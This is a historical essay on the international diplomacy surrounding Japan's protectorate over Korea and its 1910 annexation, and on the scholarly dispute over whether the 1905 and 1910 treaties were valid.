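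In *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to John Hay*, dated 28 January 1905, the American president had already told his secretary of state that the United States could not intervene for Korea against Japan. Koreans, he wrote, "could not strike one blow in their own defense". Roosevelt also wanted neither Russia nor Japan to become too strong in East Asia. Johnson adds that officials in Washington saw Korea as a backward country that Japan ought to civilise. American diplomats in Seoul generally had a higher opinion of Korea, but newspapers at home took much of their Korean news from correspondents in Japan.

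On 27 July 1905 William Howard Taft, Roosevelt's secretary of war, talked with Katsura, the Japanese prime minister, in Tokyo. According to the record in "The World and Japan" Database's *The Taft - Katsura Agreement* (1905), Katsura said that Japan had no aggressive designs on the Philippines, which the United States ruled, and that he wanted a good understanding between Japan, Britain and the United States. He also said that Korea, left to itself, would go back to making careless agreements with other powers, and that Japan had to prevent this.

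Taft replied that, in his "personal opinion", Japan could reasonably establish a suzerainty over Korea, to the extent of requiring Korea to get Japan's consent for treaties. He thought Roosevelt would agree but said he had no authority to promise it. Roosevelt cabled Taft on 31 July that the conversation was "absolutely correct in every respect", as quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Taft-Katsura Memorandum*.

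In the memorandum, neither Taft nor Katsura made his statement conditional on the other's or promised to do anything. The text therefore does not support Kim's claim that it was a secret pact in which Roosevelt traded Korea for the Philippines. According to ICAS's *The Taft-Katsura Agreed Memorandum* (1905), Taft left it to Elihu Root, the new secretary of state, to decide whether to show the document to the American minister in Tokyo. The historian Tyler Dennett made it public only in 1924.

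The memorandum was still useful to Japan, because Katsura now knew that the American president would not object. But Taft had approved less than Japan took in November 1905. He had approved a Japanese veto over Korea's treaties, which would have left Korea its own foreign ministry and legations. That would have gone not much further than Korea's agreement in August 1904 to consult Japan before making treaties.

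Russia gave its consent in the Portsmouth peace treaty of 5 September. In Article II, quoted in Song Ji-ye's 2026 study of the Russian consul dispute, Russia recognised Japan's "predominant political, military, and economic interests" in Korea and agreed not to obstruct any "direction, protection, and supervision" that Japan thought necessary. Russians in Korea were to have the same rights as citizens of the most favoured nation. The article did not mention a protectorate or specify the status of Russia's own treaty with Korea.

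Gojong had wanted a representative at Portsmouth. Syngman Rhee, who later became South Korea's first president, travelled to the United States to serve as one, but the American government replied that he was not entitled to speak for the emperor.

### Hulbert's mission and the closing of the legations

Gojong's next appeal was a letter to Roosevelt, dated 16 October 1905. He wrote it in Chinese to get it past Japanese surveillance and chose the American teacher Homer Hulbert to deliver it. According to The Korea Times' *Gojong's 1905 letter to US president found after 121 years* (2026), the original turned up in the Library of Congress in April 2026 with Hulbert's handwritten translation. Gojong argued that Japan would lose the moral prestige it had won as an enlightened power if it broke its promises to Korea. He asked Roosevelt not to become a party to "the extinguishment of our last hope".

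The letter travelled in the American diplomatic pouch rather than with Hulbert, with the help of Edwin Morgan, the American minister in Seoul. Hulbert later called this a mistake, because Morgan told the State Department in advance that an agent was coming. Kim believes that officials then deliberately kept Hulbert waiting until Japan had announced the treaty. Hulbert finally saw Root on 25 November.

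On the same day, in *The Secretary of State to the Diplomatic Officers of the United States* (1905), Root told American diplomats that the legation in Seoul "has been withdrawn". He had known for several days that the treaty was doubtful, because Morgan had reported on 21 November that Japanese gendarmes and police surrounded the building during the talks, and that the Korean ministers could not be considered to have acted "entirely as free agents". The delay probably made little difference to the outcome, since Roosevelt had decided ten months earlier not to help Korea.

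Japan's foreign minister thanked the Americans, in a telegram left at the State Department, for "promptly taking the initiative action" to close their legation in Seoul. Germany and Italy also withdrew their legations, and most foreign diplomats had left the city by early December. On 12 December, Japan's chargé in Washington announced that the Korean legation and consulates in the United States were closing.

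Gojong kept appealing to the United States. He sent his minister in Paris, Min Yeong-chan, to Washington, and had a telegram sent to Hulbert through Chefoo in China. In it he said that Japan had extorted the treaty "at the point of the sword" and added, "I never consented to it and I never will." The State Department received this message on 12 December. A week later Root told Min that the United States would not use its good offices, because Korea had put itself so far under Japan's protection by the agreements of 1904 that the good offices clause could no longer apply. Those agreements had seemed to leave Korea's diplomacy intact, but Washington now used them as a reason to ignore Korea's appeals.

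At the end of November Gojong had also asked Horace Allen, the former American minister, to hire influential lawyers and politicians. The papers sent to Allen included blank letters bearing the imperial seal and, apparently, a proposal that the United States and Britain share the protectorate with Japan. Allen could not find anyone with enough influence over Roosevelt. In February 1906 he gave up and returned what was left of the $10,000 he had received.

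Gojong's best-known denial that he had consented to the 1905 treaty was a letter with his seal. Douglas Story, a correspondent for the London *Tribune*, obtained it in Seoul, where he had come after meeting Korean exiles in Shanghai. The letter also objected to a Japanese Resident-General and said that Gojong would accept joint protection by the powers for up to five years. Story took it to the British legation in Beijing.

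Historians understandably give different dates for this letter, given how slowly it became public. Kim dates the document to 29 January 1906, its full publication in the *Tribune* to 1 December, and its appearance in Bethell's newspaper to 16 January 1907. In July 1907, a New Zealand newspaper reproduced by Papers Past still described the protest as recent.

Gojong's letters to nine heads of state, dated 22 June 1906, never reached them. In the letters, he proposed taking the dispute to an international court and named Hulbert as his special envoy. Hulbert kept all nine and later said that Gojong's abdication had prevented him from delivering them.

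### The dispute over the Russian consul-general

Although the legations had closed, recognition of Japan's position was still not fully settled in 1906. Russia wanted to send Georgy Plançon to Seoul as consul-general, which required an exequatur, a permit from the host country's government. In January 1906 the Japanese foreign minister, Katō Takaaki, said that Japan would have to issue the permit. Russia asked for the legal basis of this claim.

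Russia based its argument on its 1884 treaty with Korea, which provided for consuls there. Gojong had cancelled the treaty by edict in May 1904 under Japanese pressure. Grigory Kozakov, the Russian chargé in Tokyo, replied that one party could not end such a treaty alone when the two countries were not at war. He also argued that Korea had handed over only part of its foreign affairs in 1905, and that the 1905 treaty required Japan to ensure that Korea's existing treaties were carried out. He pointed out that Bulgaria was not fully independent either, but its own ruler issued permits to consuls.

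Japan replied that Gojong's edict was valid, that Korea had in any case become Japan's ally against Russia through the February 1904 Protocol, and that Russia's rights in Korea now came only from the Portsmouth treaty. Song thinks the wording of the 1905 treaty left the question open, because "control and direction" of foreign relations did not obviously include permits for consuls. But she also finds Russia's case inconsistent and notes that Russia offered no precedent or theory for its claim that the edict had no effect.

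Japan and Russia both asked the other powers what they thought. Japan also asked about countries that Russia had not approached. The table gives the replies from Song's account.

| Government | Position in spring 1906 |
|---|---|
| Britain | Japan should issue the permit, because it now handled Korea's foreign relations in practice, as Britain did for Zanzibar |
| Germany | It was in no position to object to the 1905 treaty |
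| Italy | It sent Russia no answer, but would have followed Britain and Germany |
| Austria-Hungary | It had no interest in the matter |
| France | It had no official view; an official suggested settling each case as it arose |
| United States | It had no new consul to appoint, but accepted that it would deal with Korea through Japan |

The American reply was firmer than what Root had said a few months earlier. According to the Russian ambassador in Washington, Root had expected American consuls to keep getting their permits from the Korean government, and still regarded Korea as a party to the treaty of 1882. In May 1906 the acting secretary of state, Robert Bacon, compared Korea with Tunisia and Zanzibar, where American consuls got their permits from France and Britain. The Japanese ambassador, Aoki Shūzō, saw a weakness in the comparison because Japan had publicly promised to preserve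 Korea's independence, while Britain and France had made no such promise about Zanzibar or Tunisia.

Japanese diplomats in Berlin reported that Germany would not side with Russia because it resented Russian support for France over Morocco, a reason that had little to do with Korea.

In mid-May Russia asked Japan for the permit, but enclosed a commission from the tsar addressed to the emperor of Korea. Japan demanded a correction. Izvolsky, by then Russia's foreign minister, agreed to remove the Korean emperor's name but refused to replace it with the Japanese emperor's, because other countries' consular commissions did not name a ruler. Itō, following the talks from Seoul, pointed out that this was the usual practice everywhere and had nothing to do with Korea. Izvolsky then changed the form of Russian consular commissions worldwide so that he could leave the name out.

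The Japanese suspected that Russia was keeping a way to challenge the protectorate later. In July they offered to accept a commission without a name if Russia recognised in writing that Japan's protectorate over Korea was lawful and accepted that the treaty of 1884 was no longer in force. Izvolsky agreed to the first condition but left the second for separate talks.

The two sides then argued over the wording. Russia's note of 26 July, in French, recognised Japan's right to *diriger entièrement* ("direct entirely") Korea's external affairs. Motono Ichirō, the Japanese minister in St Petersburg, wanted the word "protectorate". Hayashi Tadasu, now foreign minister, thought the French phrase was good enough and let Plançon start work before his corrected commission arrived. Itō disliked this because he feared that Koreans would draw the wrong conclusion from a Russian consul without a Japanese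 permit, and that Plançon might never apply for one. Hayashi answered that Japan had recognised Plançon "entirely without prejudice", which left it free to withdraw the recognition.

When Plançon reached Seoul in August, the Korean newspaper *Daehan Maeil Sinbo* took his temporary permit, as Itō had expected, as a sign that Russia and other powers did not accept Japan's control of Korean diplomacy. Two days later the Residency-General published its own version in the *Japan Times*, which foreign diplomats read, stressing that Russia had recognised Japan's authority. The Meiji emperor issued the full permit on 21 November 1906, ten months after the argument began.

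Song concludes that the 1905 treaty's validity was still open to dispute, and Japan's anxiety over a single word supports this. But the dispute also helped Japan. When Russia raised the question, Britain, Germany and the United States had to state a position on Japan's control of Korean diplomacy, and none of them took Russia's side. Russia also never raised the strongest objection to the treaty, which was that Japan had used force in November 1905. Its diplomats knew about the force but argued only about their own treaty rights, because they wanted to keep their privileges in overland trade and a concession at the port of Masan.

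### The agreements with Russia and the Manchurian railways

On 30 July 1907, six days after Itō and Yi Wan-yong signed the 1907 agreement, Russia and Japan concluded a convention on East Asia. In the published part, they promised to respect China's territory and equal opportunity for trade there. In the secret part, they divided Manchuria into a Russian sphere in the north and a Japanese one in the south. Russia also promised not to obstruct the "further development" of Japan's relations with Korea, and Japan recognised Russia's special interests in Outer Mongolia. Izvolsky had refused to write "protectorate" in 1906, but he now accepted a phrase that was more useful to Japan because it was broad enough to include annexation.

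Britain no longer restrained Japan either. Katayama finds no sign that British diplomats criticised the suppression of the July riots in Seoul, although they had regularly warned Japan against harsh rule before 1905. They were more worried that Roosevelt might listen to Gojong's envoys, but he had told Root that he would not see them under any circumstances.

Russia still hoped to prevent annexation itself. In the spring of 1910 Izvolsky repeatedly warned Motono against it. According to a British report cited by Lone, Izvolsky said that Motono would then put on "a bulldog expression" and completely change his tone. But by then Russia needed Japan's help against an American plan for Manchuria.

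Philander Knox, President Taft's secretary of state, proposed in late 1909 that the powers lend China the money to buy the railways in Manchuria and supervise them jointly. Russia owned the main northern line and Japan the southern one. If they refused, he wanted the powers to build a competing railway together. Knox meant to protect China and open the region to American business, but his plan gave Russia and Japan a common interest in keeping the Americans out. They rejected it in January 1910. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, thought Knox had "totally disregarded the legitimate interests of both Russia and Japan".

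On 4 July 1910 Russia and Japan signed a second convention, agreeing to defend the existing arrangements in Manchuria and, secretly, to support each other if anyone threatened their spheres of influence. Russia could hardly quarrel with Japan over Korea after that. The treaty of annexation followed seven weeks later. The American plan, though it did not concern Korea, probably removed the last serious diplomatic obstacle to annexation.

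### Britain and the tariff

Grey had no political objection to annexation, but British merchants had reason to worry about trade. Korea's treaties kept its import duties low. If Korea became part of Japan, Japanese duties could apply there, and a law Japan had just passed would raise those duties from 1911.

Japan met this concern in a declaration on 29 August 1910, the day annexation took effect. It promised to keep Korea's existing duties on foreign goods for ten years. For the same period, foreign ships could keep trading between Korean ports, and between those ports and the open ports of Japan. All of Korea's open ports except Masan would stay open. Japan's own treaties with the powers would apply in Korea as far as practicable.

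The loss of the consular courts bothered some diplomats. Thomas O'Brien, the American ambassador in Tokyo, did not expect much law and justice in Korea, since there was "precious little of that in Japan". His government did not contest the annexation. Katsura wrote in September that only the Chinese seemed upset, and this could not be helped for the moment.

Japan had worked hard for this result. *Politics of Annexation* (2022) argues that Itō and Komura cared more about diplomatic relations than about conditions inside Korea when they considered annexation. The ten-year tariff promise fits this view well, because it was much more specific than any promise the annexation treaty made to ordinary Koreans.

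### Could another power have stopped Japan?

Only a war could have forced Japan out of Korea after 1905. Russia had just fought one and lost, and Britain and the United States had far too little at stake there to fight another. They could have refused to recognise the protectorate without going to war, but that would not have removed Japanese troops from Korea. It would also have endangered Britain's alliance with Japan, which helped protect India.

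Britain and the United States had some influence over Japan in the spring and summer of 1905, when Japan was running out of money for the war and wanted Roosevelt's help in making peace. The two powers could have asked Japan to let Korea keep its legations, or to accept a fixed date for reviewing the protectorate. Japan might have refused, since it had gone to war largely over Korea. But the cabinet in Tokyo cared a great deal about foreign consent, and Katsura would have found it awkward to reject a limit that Taft had described. Asking would have carried little risk if Britain and the United States were prepared to drop the matter.

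Gojong and Plançon also proposed sharing control of Korea in January 1906. Gojong offered to accept joint protection for five years. Plançon recommended an international agreement that would make Korea semi-independent, like Egypt or Bulgaria, and prevent Japan from annexing it. The tsar approved Plançon's report, but Russia spent the following months arguing about a consul's permit instead of pursuing the agreement. It would also have needed the support of Britain and the United States, which had already accepted Japan's sole control.

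## Protectorate law and the dispute over the treaties' validity

In 1906, while the Residency-General was setting up its offices in Seoul, two Japanese professors of international law argued about how much power a protector could exercise inside the country it protected. The governments that accepted Japan's protectorate did not ask this question. Later lawyers and historians have argued more about whether Korea ever validly agreed to the protectorate.

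### Ariga, Tachi and the classes of protectorate

Ariga Nagao of Waseda University had been legal adviser to the Japanese army in its wars with China and Russia. The army and navy ministries paid for him to study in Europe in 1895–96, when France's expedition to Madagascar had prompted many books on protectorates. He published his own, *On Protectorate*, in 1906. According to *Controversy on protectorate* (Nishi, Toyoda and colleagues, 2022), he thought that the Japanese had acquired a large protectorate without a clear idea of what one was.

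Ariga sorted protectorates into four classes by how they came about, and put Korea in the second. In the first class, a civilised but weak state lies between stronger ones, and a power with an interest in its survival helps it without interfering in its government or diplomacy. In the second, a state on an important trade route refuses to deal with other countries or cannot bear the responsibilities of doing so, and the power with the greatest interest there exercises part of the state's sovereignty on its behalf.

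In his view, Korea kept its full sovereignty and lacked only the ability to exercise it. Japan could use Korea's powers but was "ethically obliged to take care of the interests of Korea above all" and had to make the country rich and strong as quickly as possible. This reasoning allowed Japan to go beyond diplomacy, since preparing a state to manage its own affairs might well require control of its finances or courts. But Japan would hold those powers for Korea's sake and for a limited time, which is hard to reconcile with annexation.

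Tachi Sakutarō taught at the University of Tokyo and advised the Foreign Ministry. He objected that the political origins of a protectorate are often too complicated to work out from treaties and official papers, so they cannot define a legal class. He looked only at what the protected state could still do. Some protected states keep their own diplomats under supervision, while others leave all their diplomacy to the protector, as Korea did after November 1905. Tachi did not think this gave Japan a duty to educate Korea. He wrote that Japan might cut Korea off from other countries still further if its interests urgently required it, and that the legal definition of a protectorate "would not impose any restrictions". Nishi and colleagues take this to mean that the definition would not restrict even annexation.

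The two men also disagreed about Japan's earlier promises to guarantee Korean independence. "May a State tell a lie?" Ariga asked. He tried to reconcile the promises with the protectorate by arguing that Korea depended on Japan but was still independent in relation to all other states. Tachi defined an independent state as one whose diplomacy no other state restricts, so by his definition the 1905 treaty ended Korea's independence. He held that this treaty overrode the earlier ones. Tachi described the treaty's effect more honestly than Ariga did, but his argument works only if the 1905 treaty was valid.

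Both men accepted that Korea was still a state in law under the protectorate. Tachi explained this by distinguishing between holding rights and exercising them, as German jurists such as Paul Heilborn had done. A child with a guardian is still a legal person and can own property, although the guardian signs for the child. Japan needed Korea to have this status because only a state could sign the 1907 agreement or cede its sovereignty in 1910.

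Nishi and colleagues point out that Heilborn's comparison of a protectorate to guardianship leaves out the court. In family law, a guardian must act in the child's interest, and a court can intervene if he does not, but no court supervised Japan. The annexation treaty was comparable to a contract by which a child gave its guardian everything it owned, which a family court would certainly have scrutinized.

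Neither professor could appeal to settled law. Song's study of the Russian consul dispute cites recent work by Oh Si-jin, who finds that older forms of protection and newer colonial ones coexisted in the nineteenth century without agreed rules. Even Itō's Egyptian model divided writers in Japan, with some promoting it from 1904 and others opposing it, according to Mizutani's *Transimperial Genealogies of Korea as a Protectorate* (2019).

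### Threats against the ministers

Under international law in 1905, a state could not invalidate a treaty by showing that a stronger state had threatened it with war, because then no peace treaty would have bound a defeated state. But it could reject a treaty if its negotiator had signed under personal threat. The argument that Korea was coerced therefore depends much more on what Itō and the soldiers did to particular people in the palace than on how many troops Japan had in Korea.

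In 1906, the French jurist Francis Rey argued that the treaty was void because Japan had extracted Korea's consent by violence and had already bound itself to guarantee Korean independence. Sakamoto Shigeki (1995), a Japanese specialist in treaty law, covers the dispute between French and Japanese scholars in *日韓保護条約の効力* ("The Validity of the Japan–Korea Protectorate Treaty").

In 1935 scholars at Harvard drafted a code of treaty law. Their examples of coercion were the treatment of the Korean emperor and his ministers in 1905, the surrounding of the Polish parliament in 1773 and the American troops around Haiti's national assembly in 1915. Humphrey Waldock, a British lawyer preparing rules on treaties for the United Nations International Law Commission, repeated the list in 1963 and added Hitler's treatment of the Czechoslovak president and foreign minister in 1939.

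The commission's 1963 report became important in the modern dispute after Totsuka, a Japanese human rights lawyer, came across it in a London library in 1992. In *Japan's Colonization of Korea in Light of International Law* (2011), he recalls showing a draft article about it to a member of parliament, whose office warned that publishing it could get him killed. He did not publish the article until 2006. Totsuka reads the report as identifying the 1905 treaty as void.

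Waldock was more cautious, calling the examples "alleged instances". He took the Korean one from the Harvard draft without examining the evidence, so the two documents do not independently confirm each other. His draft rule let the injured state annul the treaty from the beginning, denounce it or approve it. The Vienna Convention of 1969 is stricter and gives no legal effect to consent obtained by coercing a representative. In reply to Totsuka's argument, Japan's Foreign Ministry has said that the commission's later report, of 1966, did not address the validity of the 1905 treaty.

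If Gojong spoke for Korea, it could meet even Waldock's weaker test, because he rejected the treaty within weeks. Under the draft, a state could also lose its right to object by acting as if it accepted a treaty. Korean cabinets worked under the 1905 treaty for almost five years, but with the Japanese army in their capital. In a separate rule on force against a state, Waldock counted later approval only if the state gave it after the coercion had ended.

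According to Totsuka, Sakamoto accepts that the rule on personal coercion already existed in 1905 but finds it hard to tell whether the events in the palace fall under it. If gendarmes did drag away the prime minister, Han Gyu-seol, he was the clearest victim, but he never agreed to the treaty. The consent that mattered most was that of the foreign minister, Pak Je-sun, and no account describes a threat directed at him personally. Still, soldiers surrounded the palace, and if Pak and his colleagues knew that the Japanese were holding Han, they had reason to fear for themselves. This is a good argument that they were personally coerced, but it depends on the disputed account of how Han left the room.

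### Full powers, ratification and the missing title

In the 1990s Yi Tae-jin, a historian at Seoul National University, began to make a different argument, based on missing documents. A ruler who makes a formal treaty normally issues full powers, a document authorising a named person to sign, and after the signing ratifies the treaty by confirming the text in another document. The 1905 treaty has a signed text but no full powers and no ratification by either emperor. Yi argues that an agreement transferring a country's diplomacy or internal government needs all three documents, and that Korea therefore never concluded the treaty.

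The Korean original also has no title, which Totsuka takes as a sign that it was never more than a draft. Contemporaries had to name it themselves. Song notes that the *Hwangseong Sinmun* called it the "five-article treaty" and the *Daehan Maeil Sinbo* the "new Korea–Japan treaty". In *Treaties Leading to Japan's Annexation of Korea*, Yi adds that Japan inserted words into the English versions of the agreements to convince Western governments that the agreements were in order.

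The missing title may be a sign of haste, since the two sides were still changing the wording late at night. It is weak evidence against the treaty's validity, because two governments can bind themselves with an untitled document.

The lack of ratification is much more serious. Totsuka surveyed the works Japanese lawyers were reading at the time, including the leading law schools' textbooks, and found 21 that supported the need for ratification and none that denied it. One standard work, by the English jurist William Edward Hall and translated by Tachi Sakutarō in 1899, stated that a treaty's ratification by the state's supreme treaty-making power "is necessary to its validity". Kurachi Tetsukichi, the official who later chose the word *heigō* for the annexation, taught the same rule in his own textbook.

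Hall allowed exceptions to the requirement of ratification, such as when the parties agreed to do without it or when an official acted within the ordinary powers of his post. A foreign minister could settle many matters under those powers, but surrendering all of his country's diplomacy was not an ordinary use of them. Korean law also required the emperor to approve treaties with his signature and seal. Totsuka concedes that a breach of Korean law does not by itself make a treaty void between states.

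Gojong seems to have expected to make the final decision. In the Japanese record of his meeting with Itō on 15 November, he said that the foreign minister would negotiate and that the government would form its opinion and then ask for his approval. Yi holds that Itō asked for an edict appointing a Korean plenipotentiary and that Gojong refused. Unno Fukuju, a historian at Meiji University in Tokyo, replies that Yi has misread the record and that Itō wanted only an order for Pak to negotiate and sign.

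### Unno's comparison with other treaties

Unno (1999) set out the main reply to Yi in *明治期における条約の形式と締結手続き* ("The Form and Procedure of Treaties in the Meiji Period"). He examined how Japan normally made agreements with any country. A 1924 Foreign Ministry manual describes three procedures: a treaty ratified by both rulers, an agreement between the two governments that the Japanese emperor had approved, and an agreement between the governments made without seeking his approval. Unno found no document explaining which procedure applied to which subjects, so he inferred this from examples.

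States usually ratified treaties on peace, commerce and territory, but often did not ratify political agreements, even very important ones. Britain and Japan concluded their 1902 alliance and its 1905 renewal without full powers or ratification. In July 1907 Japan and Russia concluded a fisheries convention with full powers and ratification, and two days later divided Manchuria in an agreement that had neither. Japan's foreign minister had asked for the looser form, telling his envoy to name the two governments in the text instead of the two emperors.

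Unno suspects that Japanese cabinets wanted to keep such agreements away from the Privy Council, which normally examined treaties that needed ratification. The council's vice-president and fourteen other members complained to the Meiji emperor that the government had told them about the February 1904 Protocol only after it was concluded.

The table shows where Unno places the five agreements that Yi disputes.

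| Agreement | Unno's class | What the Japanese emperor had approved | Full powers from the two emperors |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1904 Protocol | Approved by the Japanese emperor | The final text, by the day before signing | No |
| August 1904 agreement on advisers | Between governments only | Nothing | No |
| 1905 treaty | Approved by the Japanese emperor | A draft, before the Koreans obtained changes | No |
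| 1907 agreement | Approved by the Japanese emperor | The general policy, but not the text | No |
| 1910 treaty of annexation | Approved by the Japanese emperor | The final text, on the day of signing | Yes |

Unno concludes that the agreements were unjust in content but regular in form. His evidence shows that Japanese officials were also sometimes lax about procedure. In July 1907 Itō cabled the text of the new agreement to Tokyo at 1:20 a.m. and signed it that day without waiting for an answer.

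Yi had also argued that Japan observed treaty formalities carefully until 1894 and neglected them once it wanted to take over Korea. He counted six early treaties that had full powers and either ratification or an equivalent royal letter. Unno found that only two of the six were ratified, the treaty of 1876 and a supplement to it in 1882. The royal letters that Yi accepts in place of ratification were apologies for attacks on the Japanese legation. Unno remarks that if such a letter could ratify a treaty, then the letter that a Korean envoy brought to Tokyo in April 1904 ratified the February 1904 Protocol, which Yi considers void.

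Unno's argument is stronger. Yi repeats the claim in his chapter of Doh's *One Hundred Years after Japan's Forced Annexation of Korea* (2015). He still treats the Japanese emperor's acceptance of a Korean letter in 1885 as a form of ratification, although he has not found a Japanese ratification document.

Yi's other answer is stronger. He objected that Unno had left protectorate treaties out of his list of agreements that needed full powers. Unno replied that he was describing Japanese practice, and that Japan had made only one protectorate treaty, the one in dispute. His comparison therefore includes no close parallel to that treaty. Britain, for instance, did not give up control of its foreign relations when it allied with Japan. When Yi wrote again in 2000, he asked in his title whether a country could give up its sovereign rights in a simplified treaty. None of Unno's examples shows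 a country doing so.

Totsuka criticises Unno for relying on a Japanese manual, which Totsuka dates to 1936, on a question of international law. This is partly unfair, because Unno used the manual to classify actual agreements from the period, and those agreements show what governments accepted. If the textbook rule requiring ratification had no exceptions, the Anglo-Japanese alliance would also have been void. More likely, states could do without ratification when both wanted to.

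Unno insists that the two parties to a treaty choose its form together. When Japan proposed to sign the 1902 alliance without full powers, it offered to obtain them if Britain preferred. Sakamoto finds no trace of such a discussion with the Koreans in 1905. Unno answers that Itō made the form clear enough when he told Gojong to leave the matter to Hayashi and Pak. But Itō had also told Gojong that the draft was final. Korea's agreement to an informal treaty is valid only if its agreement to the treaty itself was, so the dispute over form depends on the dispute over coercion.

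### The documents of 1907 and 1910

Yi Wan-yong signed the 1907 agreement four days after Sunjong became emperor, again without full powers or ratification. Yi Tae-jin also argues that someone falsified Sunjong's signature on Korean state papers. If he is right, a decree from these years that carries Sunjong's name is poor evidence of what Sunjong wanted.

The annexation treaty has the most complete documentation of the five treaties. Sunjong gave Yi Wan-yong full powers on the day of the signing, and the treaty states that both emperors had approved it, but it has no ratification clause. Unno thinks Japan used this prior approval to avoid ratification afterwards, and he concedes that a treaty of this kind should have taken the form that requires ratification. His comparison therefore helps Japan's case least for this treaty.

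Yi Tae-jin found that the Korean and Japanese copies of the annexation treaty have the same paper, binding and lettering. He concludes that Japan prepared both, and that Korea did not consent. The first conclusion is convincing and agrees with what Terauchi's staff recorded about drafting the terms. The matching copies are weaker evidence for the second, because a government can willingly sign a document that the other side has prepared. In 1910, however, Japan controlled the ministries that would normally have drawn up a Korean copy.

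Yi also argues that the treaty failed at its last step. Opinio Juris' *The Case of the Wrong Seal* (2010) reports that Korea's proclamation of 29 August lacked the state seal. The Korea Times adds that Sunjong refused to sign it, apparently to reject the annexation. A missing signature does not prove that he refused, although it is odd that he signed the full powers and not the proclamation. The legal effect of the missing seal and signature is also doubtful, because the treaty was to take effect when the governments published it and did not require new approval from either emperor at that point.

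Some critics argue that the annexation was invalid even if its own documents were in order. In a 1993 statement that Totsuka helped to prepare for a UN human rights body, the International Fellowship of Reconciliation reasoned that if the 1905 treaty was void, the post of Resident-General had no legal existence. On this reasoning, Itō had no right to remove Gojong, and Terauchi in effect represented both countries in 1910. The point about Terauchi representing both sides is stronger than the one about his post, because Japan could not properly negotiate with a cabinet whose members held office only with Japan's consent. The legal status of the post matters less, since Japan could send a negotiator to Seoul under any title.

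### "Already null and void"

When Japan and South Korea established diplomatic relations in 1965, neither would change its position on whether the old treaties had ever been valid. Article II of their treaty on basic relations confirms that all treaties concluded between the two empires on or before 22 August 1910 are "already null and void". The article gives no date from which they were void, so each government could sign it and tell its own parliament that its position had prevailed.

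The 1965 Treaty on Basic Relations describes the treaties between the two empires as "already null and void." South Korea reads this to mean that they were void from the beginning. Japan emphasizes "already" and holds that they were valid and later lapsed. In November 1965 the head of the Foreign Ministry's treaty bureau told a parliamentary committee in Tokyo that 52 of the agreements had expired at annexation and that only the annexation treaty had lasted until Korea became independent. The English text prevails if the Korean and Japanese versions differ, but the English wording is itself ambiguous.

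Later Japanese governments have gone further in apologising than in changing their legal position. In October 1995 the prime minister, Murayama Tomiichi, accepted political and moral responsibility but told parliament that the annexation treaty was legally concluded and valid in the circumstances of its time. In August 2010 a later prime minister, Kan Naoto, apologised for colonial rule imposed on Koreans "against their will", but did not say whether the treaty had been lawful. A group of Korean and Japanese intellectuals had declared it void that May.

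In February 2005 South Korea's Independence Hall, a national museum, declared the 1905 treaty void. Its director, Kim Sam-ung (2005), wrote that no Korean state body had done so before, and that North and South Korea jointly confirmed the position that summer. He explained that if the treaty was void, Japan's 1909 agreement with China over Gando might be void too. In that agreement Japan recognised Gando, a district north of the Tumen river that Korea also claimed, as Chinese territory in return for railway and mining rights. Kim argued that a protector could not give away Korean land even under a valid treaty. He also wanted Korea to recover its former legation in Washington, which it had bought for $25,000 in 1891 and the Japanese ambassador sold for $10 in 1910.

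South Korean courts have given the question practical importance. In October 2018 the Supreme Court ordered Nippon Steel to pay 100 million won to each of four men for wartime forced labour. The judges treated Japanese rule as an illegal occupation and held that the 1965 claims settlement did not cover damages arising from it. Japan objected that the settlement had resolved all such claims completely and finally. The court based its view of colonial rule on South Korea's constitution, so it did not need to decide what happened in the palace in 1905 or whether Gojong had to ratify the treaty.

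### The limits of the law of 1905

The law of 1905 is fairly clear about coercion, but applying it depends on what happened to the ministers in the palace, which is a question of fact. The law on ratification is unclear because textbooks described ratification as a requirement, but governments often did without it.

Nobody could have obtained a ruling on the treaty's validity at the time, because international arbitration needed the agreement of both states and Japan had no reason to submit a treaty that the other powers were already accepting. If a court had found the treaty void, Japan would have needed another legal basis for its rule. The law of the period let a victor annex a country it had conquered in war, but Japan and Korea had not been at war.

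Song doubts that the legal argument can achieve what its Korean supporters want. Colonial powers had made the international law of 1905, and they used protectorate treaties to justify taking more colonies. A lawyer who applies their rules faithfully may excuse Japan for doing what those powers allowed one another to do. A finding that the treaty was valid would therefore be little evidence that Japan treated Korea justly.

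Mori Mayuko, a historian whose work Song cites, thinks that the two sides' arguments about legality never converge. She puts more weight on the fact that many Koreans neither agreed to Japanese rule nor welcomed it, and that Japan sought to justify governing them through treaties.

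## Was annexation planned from 1905 or reached by stages?

Japan's cabinet adopted a policy of protection over Korea in May 1904 and a policy of annexation in July 1909. Historians disagree about what Japan's leaders wanted in between, partly because the claim that they planned the annexation can mean that they intended to end the Korean state, to do so in 1910, or to create the kind of colony Korea became. A minister in 1905 might have expected Japan to absorb Korea one day without having a date in mind, and he might also have wanted Koreans to keep their own government inside the Japanese empire.

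### A settled design or a late decision

Much Korean scholarship treats the agreements of 1904 to 1910 as a single design. Yi Tae-jin, who disputes their validity, sees them as one series that Japan forced on Korea. Young Ick Lew, quoted in Frog in a Well, writes that Japan's leaders "long had schemed to annex Korea". In Korean collective memory, according to Babicz, the process began with the Meiji Restoration of 1868. Some Japanese historians have also seen a single process. Fujimura wrote in 1972 that annexation completed the absorption of Korea that began with the February 1904 Protocol.

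The main evidence that Japan planned annexation from 1905 is the sequence of agreements. Each one gave Japan powers that helped it obtain the next, and Japan gave none of them back. But the record would look much the same if Japan had taken what it could at each opportunity, without a plan.

Peter Duus finds "much greater tentativeness" in Japanese policy, and Hilary Conroy had also doubted, in a 1960 book, that there was a long-standing plot. Duus argues that the Meiji leaders took several decades to agree on what to do about Korea, and arguably did not make up their minds until the cabinet decision of May 1904. But that decision was about controlling Korea, and neither it nor the April 1905 resolution on a treaty of protection named annexation as an aim. Ministers could have agreed on both measures while disagreeing about whether Korea should survive as a state.

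The Japanese government said that circumstances had forced it to annex Korea. In "The World and Japan" Database's *Declarations as to the Annexation of Korea to the Empire of Japan* (1910), it cited continuing disorder and "a spirit of suspicion" after more than four years of "earnest and laborious" reform. But the cabinet had chosen annexation thirteen months before this declaration. Itō had told the Korean ministers in August 1906 that the reforms would need about five years, and the cabinet made its decision less than three years later.

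### The argument about Itō

Most of the recent debate concerns Itō, who governed Korea for three years and publicly denied that he wanted to annex it. The librarian Nikai Hiroyuki summarised the main positions in アジ研ワールド・トレンド (2010), a magazine of Japan's Institute of Developing Economies.

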